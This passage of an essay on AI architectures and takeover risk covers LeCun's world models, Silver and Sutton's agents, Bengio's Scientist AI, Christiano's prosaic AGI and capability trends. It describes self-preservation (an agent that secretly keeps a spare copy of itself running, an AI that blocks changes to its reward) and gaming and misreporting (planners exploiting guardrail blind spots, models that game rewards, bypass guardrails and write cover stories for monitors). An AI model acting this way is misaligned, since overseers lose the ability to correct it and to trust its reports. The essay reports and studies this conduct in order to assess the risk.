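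The encoder can also leave out everything by giving the same list of numbers for every frame. The predictor then only has to repeat that list, and the loss is zero. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, defines this failure, called collapse, as all representations converging to one constant and becoming useless. An LLM doesn't have this problem because its targets are real words, which the network can't change.

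One way to prevent collapse is to compute the targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow the first copy's and are not trained directly. Another method, VICReg, keeps each number in the representation varying by at least a set amount across inputs, and keeps the numbers as independent of one another as possible. SIGReg, the method LeCun's group now favours, pushes the representations as a whole towards a round, bell-shaped cloud, which a constant can't form because it is a single point.

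A subtler kind of collapse appeared when LeCun's group moved to varied footage of real robots. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) found that the encoder kept the background and dropped the robot arm. The background hardly changes within a clip, so it is easier to predict than the moving arm. Planning performance fell to zero. They fixed this by also training the model to infer the action taken between two successive representations, which requires it to keep track of the arm.

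### Choosing actions by their predicted cost

With a world model in place, the agent acts by searching. It imagines a series of actions, adds up the costs of the predicted results, and looks for a series with a lower total. LeCun's 2026 slides put a task cost at the end of the plan and guardrail costs, which stand for safety constraints, at every step:

total = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs along the way

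Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a hot pan to a table four metres away, and somebody is standing on the direct route. The task cost is the distance left at the end of the plan, in metres. The guardrail adds 5 for any step that brings the pan close to a person.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail costs at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the table | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 |
| Around the counter, ending a metre short | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
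| Stay where it is | 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

The robot takes the first step around the counter, looks again, and makes a new plan from there. Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, to control machines for decades. Learning the model from data such as video is new.

LeCun bases his safety claim on this search. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) described the systems he wants as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In another talk, which Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted this with LLMs, whose makers fine-tune them to behave well. An LLM's refusal to do something harmful is a learned tendency, and an unusual request may get around it. A guardrail cost applies to every plan the agent considers, and its designers can read the rule they wrote.

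In the sum above, though, a guardrail only adds a penalty to a plan's total and doesn't rule the plan out. If the designers had set the penalty for passing close to a person at only 0.5, the straight route would have had the lowest total. AMI Labs describes its agents as planning "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a firm limit that would rule some plans out. Even a firm limit works only if the robot correctly predicts when it is about to cross that limit.

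### What the robots have done

The first substantial test on real robots came from Meta, while LeCun still worked there. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict their representations. This stage used no data about actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. Nobody labelled the tasks in those videos or marked which attempts had succeeded.

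They gave the robot a goal by showing it a picture of the desired result. The system sampled many series of movements, kept those whose predicted outcome came closest to the picture, sampled new ones similar to them, and repeated this several times before making one move. It ran on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It brought the gripper to within four centimetres of its target, and could also grasp objects and put them elsewhere. For those longer jobs, people supplied two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so people did part of the planning.

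AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop the approach further. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its researchers have since published mostly on theory and simulated tasks, though French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also lists work on financial data.

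One of the theoretical results bears directly on safety. In May 2026 David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that a JEPA trained with SIGReg can recover the real variables behind what it sees, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the variables have to follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the training data have to cover the possible situations evenly. When a simulated two-jointed arm had tried all its positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, as they would from an agent doing a job, R² never exceeded 0.5. A benchmark paper from the same group found current models brittle.

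*H-JEPA*, published in October, addresses the difficulty of making long plans with a model that predicts one small step at a time. Errors accumulate, and the number of possible plans soon becomes unmanageable. Zhang and colleagues stacked several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down, until the lowest level picks actual movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged "ant" reached its goal 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three, and the three-level planner needed less computation than the single-level one. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%. The three-level planner did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the training episodes were too short. The researchers also used recordings of real robots, but only to compare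 the model's plans with what a human operator had done. They have not yet tested whether the gains carry over to a physical robot.

By November, *CriticJEPA* (2026) had improved on the planner while keeping the same trained world models. In its method, a separate network, trained on the paths in the world model's own training data, generates candidate plans, and the world model is used only to pick the best one. This solved the ant maze more often and with less computation than the original planner, which adjusts its actions freely to reduce the predicted cost and succeeded in 68% of the 450 trials.

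The largest model of this type comes from Meta, although French Tech Journal counts it among AMI Labs' work. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to eight billion weights on 23 data sets from 12 kinds of robot. As training compute rose, prediction error fell along a smooth curve, much as it does for LLMs, and planning succeeded more often. Models with at least two billion weights reliably kept the gripper closed around an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. In simulation, tasks that involved handling objects took more than 10²² FLOP of training, about half of what Byrnes thinks would be enough to train an entire brain-like AGI. The methods are too different for this to refute him, but nothing in *RoboJEPA* suggests that a world model makes large computers unnecessary.

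In all three robot papers, the planner minimises only the distance to a goal, and the planning formulas contain no guardrail cost. The results are therefore evidence for LeCun's world model but provide little evidence about his safety claim.

### The dispute over hard-wired costs

Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how a human-level AI would work, but he criticizes the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He argues that some of the drives LeCun suggests would set the AI against its owners, and that the ones meant to make it kind would not work.

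Hunger, pain and curiosity belong to the first group. Omohundro's argument also applies to these drives, which are written in by hand, because an AI that minds a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Byrnes argues that removing the three drives would not be enough, because the AI may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell raise the same problem. Treating the AI well would not be enough either, because people respond to kindness partly because they have drives towards friendship and fairness, which someone would first have to build into the AI.

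For the second group, LeCun's paper offers only phrases such as taking pleasure in the joy of nearby humans, so Byrnes has to guess how this would work. He imagines that people score video frames for how happy the humans in them look, a network learns to reproduce the scores, and engineers freeze it inside the cost module. An AI with this module might maximize its score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, since they would be blissful and keep thanking it. Or it might make films of happy people and discover that certain odd textures raise the score higher than any real person could.

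Networks often make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. Here the planner's search favors those mistakes, because it will choose a plan that the cost module wrongly rates as excellent. The critic has the same weakness, since it has to rate plans unlike anything the AI has tried.

This could happen with the kitchen robot's guardrail. Suppose that in a fourth plan, the robot first opens a cupboard door that hides the person from its camera, then goes straight to the table. If the world model tracks only what the camera can see, it predicts no person near the pan. The guardrail costs and the total are then zero, so the robot chooses this plan over the other three, even though the rule is still exactly as its designers wrote it.

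In one of the *H-JEPA* experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on an agent that shares four rooms with a second moving object, which occasionally jumps to a random place. The higher levels kept the agent's position but lost the other object's, because they could not predict it far enough ahead. They are supposed to drop what they cannot predict, and doing so makes planning more efficient. But people are also hard to predict, and if a level has dropped them from its representation, a guardrail at that level cannot protect them. LeCun's slides put guardrails at every level, and the lowest level keeps more detail, but it predicts only a short way ahead.

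LeCun's original design has another gap. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives. The drives are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights, so it could give a drive against hurting people almost no weight during a particular task.

One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes answered that people would then have to label states they can't interpret, and that these representations would keep changing as the AI learned while the cost module stayed the same. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the representations into text, and letting the world model learn slowly enough for its overseers to keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* grew out of this exchange and proposes changes to the architecture.

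LeCun tends to reject the premise. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance, which evolution gave to some animals but machines need not have. This addresses the fear that AI would want power for its own sake, but not Byrnes's argument, in which power is only a means to other goals.

How much this matters depends on what the system is for. AMI Labs names industrial process control first among its applications, where an engineer can measure the pressure in a tank and set a limit on it. Nobody has a comparable instrument for human welfare. LeCun's approach could well make factory controllers safer than an LLM would be in the same job, and still not show how to make an AI safe when it is free to act anywhere. The company's plans include this harder case, since LeCun says in his 2026 slides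 that it hopes in the long run to become the main provider of intelligent systems.

### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan turns out badly. Silver and Sutton, by contrast, want to build nearly everything on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue, like Byrnes, that AI trained on human data soon reaches a limit, and add that good data are running out. They think agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

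Silver and Sutton propose that an agent should have one long stream of experience, so that it can pursue goals over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. Its rewards should come from measurable results in the world. Today a person may judge an AI's cake recipe by reading it. They would rather have somebody bake the cake and report how it tastes, because a reader can reward only ideas that look good on paper.

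A person would still choose the general aim. If a user asks to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a reward, then adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction. LeCun's intrinsic cost, by contrast, must never change. Silver and Sutton count the adjustable reward as a safety feature. They suggest that if an AI set out to turn the whole planet into paperclips, as in the old example, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward long before it succeeded. They also expect the real world to slow an agent down, because even a brilliant one has to wait for the results of a drug trial.

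They also acknowledge the risks. An agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that stops thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. Byrnes, who also replied to this paper, thinks the correction mechanism would fail when most needed, because an AI that wants its current reward has a reason to hide signs of concern or prevent anyone from changing the reward. The mechanism seems most useful for an agent too weak to do either.

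Sutton has his own design for such an agent, called Oak, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches a door. The agent starts with almost no built-in knowledge. It finds features of its experience that seem to matter, such as holding a cup, sets itself the task of bringing each one about, and learns an option for each task by practising. It then learns a model of what each option leads to and how much reward it collects on the way, and uses these models to plan. The agent builds new features from those that proved useful in planning, and the cycle repeats. An agent that can pick up a cup and walk to a door could plan to bring someone coffee without considering each movement of its fingers.

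In this design, the agent learns its world model, skills and subgoals from experience, and the designer supplies only the main reward. When Sutton presented Oak in 2025, he called it a vision and said some of its steps still lacked reliable algorithms. The hardest are learning continually in a deep network without losing old skills, and inventing good new features.

The best evidence for the broader approach comes from systems built during Silver's years at DeepMind, such as AlphaZero and AlphaProof. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by trial and error. In 2024, together with a program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems worked in areas where a computer can check every result immediately and a mistake does no harm. Fitness, cooking and drug discovery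 offer neither advantage. Silver and Sutton, who now each have a company (Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab respectively), will have to overcome this to show that the method works outside games and mathematics.

Sutton differs from the others about what success would look like. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that nobody can stop the research because no single authority governs the world. He expects researchers to work out eventually how intelligence works and to go beyond the human level, and he thinks the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He suggests thinking of these beings as humanity's offspring and taking some pride in them, though he allows that people might reasonably feel otherwise.

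This is close to what others call a takeover, though Sutton thinks it could turn out well. Whether it would count as one depends on whether people agree to it, and his argument that it is inevitable doesn't rely on their agreement. So although Sutton and Silver wrote the paper together, it would be wrong to treat Oak as a plan for keeping AI under human control.

### Bengio's scientist without goals

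Bengio accepts much of the argument that AI could take over, and concludes that developers should stop building general agents until they know how to make them safe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop it.

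The system has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. It doesn't settle on the theory it likes best. It weights each theory by how probable the data make it, and averages:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories explain a chemical plant's records equally well. The chance that opening a certain valve causes an explosion is 1% under the first theory and 40% under the second. A system that happened to pick the first theory would report 1%, but the average is 20.5%, which is high enough that anyone should hesitate to open the valve.

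A Scientist AI would also treat human writing differently than an LLM does. An LLM learns to continue a text as its author would have, whether or not the author was honest. A Scientist AI would treat the fact that someone wrote a sentence as evidence and try to explain it, considering both that the sentence might be true and that its author might have had a reason to deceive.

Bengio and his colleagues suggest using such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail on other AIs. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block it if that probability is too high. This is meant to provide a judgment about harm that also reflects how unsure the system is, which LeCun's guardrails lack. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other colleagues derived mathematical bounds on the probability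 of harm and tested guardrails based on them in a simple simulated gambling problem where some choices cause an explosion. In that problem, they could list the theories and calculate with them exactly. Nobody can do that for the real world, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio expects the approximation to improve as the network gets more compute, so that a more capable system would also be safer. However, if the network leaves out the true theory, its answer can be confident and wrong.

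It is also unclear how long a system like this would stay free of goals. Anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. Bengio and his colleagues recognise this risk. The design therefore needs rules about who may use it and how. Predictions can also affect what they predict. A forecast of a bank run may start one, and a system that learned to favour forecasts that come true would in effect be steering events. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

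The most serious objection may be commercial. Companies want AI that does things, and AI that only answers questions will often be worth less to them. A safer kind of AI doesn't prevent a takeover by a more dangerous kind that somebody else builds, unless the safer kind is good enough at guarding against it.

### What each design adds to prediction

All of these proposals keep some form of prediction from data. They differ in what they attach to it.

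| Design | World model | Action | Memory | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | Learned mostly from video, predicts representations | Chosen by search through predicted outcomes | A separate module for states and costs | Fixed intrinsic costs, a task cost and guardrails |
| Silver and Sutton's agents | Learned from the agent's own actions | Learned by trial and error, then used in planning | Lasting changes to the agent over its whole life | Rewards measured in the world, open to revision |
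| Scientist AI | A weighted set of theories about what causes the data | None of its own, apart from answering | The data and theories it has gathered | None intended |

LeCun's models are closer to today's systems than his criticism of LLMs might suggest. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are transformers, and they too learn by reducing a prediction error. Oak would differ more, because it would never stop learning. Scientist AI changes the system's purpose more than its machinery. If Naudé's "different kind of AI" has to be something other than machine learning, none of these qualifies.

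The designs also conflict on safety. LeCun wants drives that nothing can alter, so that the AI can't drift towards bad behaviour. Silver and Sutton want a reward that people can correct, because the first version will probably be wrong. Each approach avoids a real weakness in the other, since fixed drives preserve their designers' mistakes and a correctable reward gives the AI something to tamper with. Bengio avoids the choice by leaving goals out, but anyone who uses a Scientist AI to guard an agent faces it again. The agent's planner would then search for actions that the guard wrongly classifies as harmless, and the arrangement's safety would depend on how few of those there are.

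## The view that today's systems, extended, are dangerous enough

LeCun, Silver, Sutton and Bengio all want to build something other than today's systems. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought developers might reach AGI without a new kind of system. In a November 2016 essay on AI alignment, he described a "prosaic" AGI that could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it with known techniques, more data and more computing power.

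Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI, built by extending today's techniques, at only "more than 10%", but thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Researchers could start at once because they already had the techniques to experiment on. If AGI arrived early, it would most likely be prosaic, and there would be the least time to prepare. He also expected that any truly new AI would reuse many of the old techniques and have the same problems.

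Christiano's example was a business run by a system trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for profit. The system might sell better goods at lower prices, but it might also lobby governments, manipulate people and extort money from them. The shareholders would do well as long as they controlled its computers and its reward. Christiano feared that such businesses would eventually become much more powerful than their owners or the police. Profit is easy to measure, but he knew of no way to write a reward for what the shareholders really wanted. They could limit what the system was allowed to do, but competitors who didn't would have an advantage.

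One reader objected that rewards shape how an agent thinks but aren't necessarily what it wants. Christiano agreed that training on profit might produce an agent that doesn't care about profit. But people can know that rewards have unpredictable effects without knowing how to choose rewards that make an agent care about the right things.

His forecast has held up well so far, although events came in a different order. He expected progress to come mainly from reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. Developers instead built the first broadly useful systems by training models to predict human text, and relied more on reinforcement learning afterwards. The transformer, which appeared a year after his essay, changed only the architecture.

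Christiano has become more worried. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his earlier view that prosaic AI would be easier to align than Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, believed, and that humanity would have several chances to recover if something went wrong. He now sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he recently saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His view is unusual even among people who worry about a takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years.

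### Rising ability on the same base

The main argument for this view is that LLMs keep getting better. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that new paradigms have proved useful when scaling up the old one stopped improving results. Scaling still improves LLMs, so the leading companies have little reason to gamble on a replacement.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models even after the best ones have mastered the older tests. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 137 in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, while models without this kind of reasoning have gained only 6. At the faster rate, the best score would have reached about 167 by November 2026. Anthropic's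 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

Progress also sped up in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, with the best score rising almost twice as fast afterwards. Around the same time, reasoning models appeared and the leading companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that the new training helped, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method rather than from extra spending.

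Critics have named abilities that LLMs lacked, such as reasoning, tool use, and staying on course through a long job. Developers added each by training the same kind of network further or by putting software around it. In one experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

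Even robots, LeCun's favourite example of what LLMs can't handle, are no longer a clear exception. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's description of a video in which the model controls real robots that unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. These tasks are easier than clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, but they go well beyond written tests such as the bar exam.

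AI systems have improved even faster at mathematics. When Byrnes published his argument in 2025, a reader who worked with mathematics complained that OpenAI's o3 model gave a faulty proof more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything nontrivial. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the model of that name.

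AI systems have also solved problems that had no known answers. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed had been unproved for more than 150 years. Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

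These results count against Byrnes's claim that imitation leaves LLMs near the limit of what people already know, since there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. One of his readers suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards might let LLMs solve kinds of problems that no human could, and that now looks right in mathematics. Byrnes could still answer that the models do this only where a program can check the result.

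### How long a task AI can do

Test scores give little idea of what a model could do if it were left to work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete measure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve that one can write as

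P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80% of one-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. The AI usually works several times faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

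METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the plot METR used until November 2026 showed a doubling every four months. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, could do four-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has since extrapolated from Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

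METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and concluded that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

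The trend in AI time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could still be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

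AI may already be speeding up the trend. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that its models were improving very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

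### Small steps towards a dangerous agent

High scores don't give a system goals, but a series of changes that customers would welcome could turn an LLM into the kind of agent Omohundro described, with goals in the wider world and a reason to avoid being shut down.

Suppose a company hires out an agent to keep online shops running. An agent doing a ten-minute repair has no reason to consider its own shutdown, but one running a shop for three months does, because the shop could go offline if the agent is switched off for a weekend. Suppose developers then train the agent by trial and error on thousands of these longer jobs, and reward it for every hour that a shop stays open. Versions that quietly keep a spare copy of themselves running will tend to score higher, even though nobody asked for one. A file of notes lets the agent carry its plan from one session to the next. If the agent no longer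 writes out its reasoning, the spare copy will look to its overseers like a routine backup.

Thorstad's reassurance that language models understand morality also weakens as this training continues. The reward in this example depends on whether the shop is open, so an agent can earn it without acting on what it learned about morality from human text, even if trial and error doesn't erase that understanding.

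People at the leading companies describe some of these changes in models they have not released. More than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills about Anthropic and OpenAI said that rapid advances had made the strongest models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. More capable models have become better at gaming their rewards, and will bypass safety guardrails if cheating raises the score. They also show less of their reasoning. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide it completely or write a harmless cover story for the people monitoring them.

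Some sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Keeping the strongest models for internal use is also under debate, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The sources describe a loss of control during tests. They are anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But these sources work with systems that outsiders can't examine, and the company responses Mills quotes don't dispute their account. Mills also notes that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

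### A company with no people

Byrnes's example of a company that reaches a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help is a demanding test for AI. The company also resembles Christiano's profit-seeking business that outgrows its owners.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried a much smaller version, described in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to alert people who sell equipment to local governments about park and water projects before the official call for bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with prices. It estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%.

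Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in at the end of a semester. But when the model asked to start sending records requests to local governments, he told it to make only a demonstration, because he feared it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. The business therefore never had to find or keep a customer. He thinks that a few hours of human work a week might be enough to make a real attempt, but that AI probably can't yet run a business consistently by itself.

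His target was also 50,000 times smaller than Byrnes's. The experiment suggests that an LLM can now do much of the work of planning a company, which leaves the parts that depend on other people and take months to succeed or fail. Results on shorter office jobs are also mixed. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

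### Work that nobody can check quickly

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each attempt within seconds, as with proofs and code. Nobody can score a new research direction that way, because it may take years to find out whether it was good.

METR's November update included tasks of this second kind. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Mollick noticed similar faults in Fable 5.2, which wrote a research paper with a clever design, then answered every criticism by adding another analysis until the paper was 182 pages long. It also built an accurate but joyless website about a poetry course. It could fix such faults in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out.

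The best figures on ordinary work come from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

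Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's plot are badly wrong. He estimates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from the benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times as great. His estimates are low partly because success falls slowly with task length in real work. For example, a curve of METR's form drawn through OpenAI's two October figures reaches 80% only at about 16 minutes.

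Part of the gap exists because the people METR timed were new to each task, and a specialist who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that, the benchmarks would still be too optimistic by a factor of three or four, probably because their tasks are tidier than real ones. Naam also finds that the 80% figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

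Breaking into a computer is checkable, because the attempt either works or fails, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests that skill. But a takeover would require keeping control of power stations, factories and supply chains for years while people try to take them back, which is much more like running Byrnes's company. An AI with today's mix of abilities could therefore do enormous damage well before it could hold on to power. A takeover also can't be attempted thousands of times until it works, as a proof can, because people would respond to the first serious failure.

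## The view that no AI capable of takeover is near

Christiano fears a catastrophe within months, and Byrnes expects a dangerous successor to LLMs in 5 to 25 years. Other researchers think both are worrying far too early. The older version of their argument is that machine learning finds patterns in data and has no goals, and that nobody knows how to build anything more dangerous.

### No labelled data for conversation

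In an interview for *Why We Can Stop Worrying About AI Taking Over* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2017), Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said he saw "no credible research path, currently" towards algorithms that set their own goals and run out of control. He worried more about sexist and racist biases in training data.

Siegel gave a technical reason for the same confidence. Nearly all the progress he saw came from supervised learning, which needs labelled examples. IBM's Watson, which beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, learned from 25,000 old questions and their answers. It split each new question into thousands of yes-or-no problems, such as whether "George Washington" answers "Who was the first president?", and looked for a confident yes. Siegel thought supervised learning could never lead to open conversation, because nobody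 had labelled data for "talking like a person". He argued that getting better at recognising trucks brings a program no closer to common sense, and concluded that people had no reason to fear superintelligence.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought AGI was possible in principle but much further off than most commentators believed. An AI that rewrites itself must first understand programs, and Brooks (2017) wrote that no existing program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He didn't expect copying the brain to be a shortcut either. Biologists had known for about thirty years the full wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, but a project to simulate the worm was less than half finished.

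Much of this is now out of date. Pretraining hides the next word of an existing text and uses it as the label, so the internet supplied a vast amount of labelled data for learning to talk like a person. Brooks's student no longer has an advantage over programs that can write a working operating system. His point about the worm may well still hold, but developers didn't need to simulate a brain to build programs that produce fluent language and code.

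Socher's claim is harder to judge. People still choose the overall task for most of today's agents, but the agents choose their own intermediate steps. Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI describe models that bypass guardrails to raise their scores, which can happen without anyone building a "self-conscious" algorithm.

### From "it can't" to "don't worry"

Even if all these technical claims had been correct, they would have supported only the first half of the argument. The chance of a takeover by 2040, for example, is the chance of one from today's kind of AI plus the chance of one from another kind. Someone who puts the first at zero still has to estimate the second. If a takeover requires an unforeseeable breakthrough, nobody can be sure that it is decades away.

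Brooks also argued that because nobody knows how to build future AI, people can credit it with any power they like, and no evidence can prove them wrong. He compared this to showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would have no idea of its limits and might suppose that it ran forever without charging or could turn lead into gold. This argument gives equally good reason to distrust detailed stories about what a superintelligence would do and assurances that it would be harmless.

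He also rejected the story of the machine that turns the world into paperclips. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing problems for people. Siegel likewise thought a superintelligence would have to be very stupid to kill everyone by accident.

They were partly right. LLMs usually do understand what people mean by an instruction, and Thorstad uses this to argue that LLMs are less dangerous than older systems. But a system can understand people's wishes without sharing them, which is the point of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. For example, an agent that cheats on a test may know that its developers wanted an honest attempt.

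Siegel's last reassurance was that although faulty machines will kill some people, their owners will take them offline and fix them. This is reasonable for a driverless car, which doesn't try to stay switched on, but less so for an agent that has a reason to avoid shutdown and can hide what has gone wrong.

### Guessing words and taking actions

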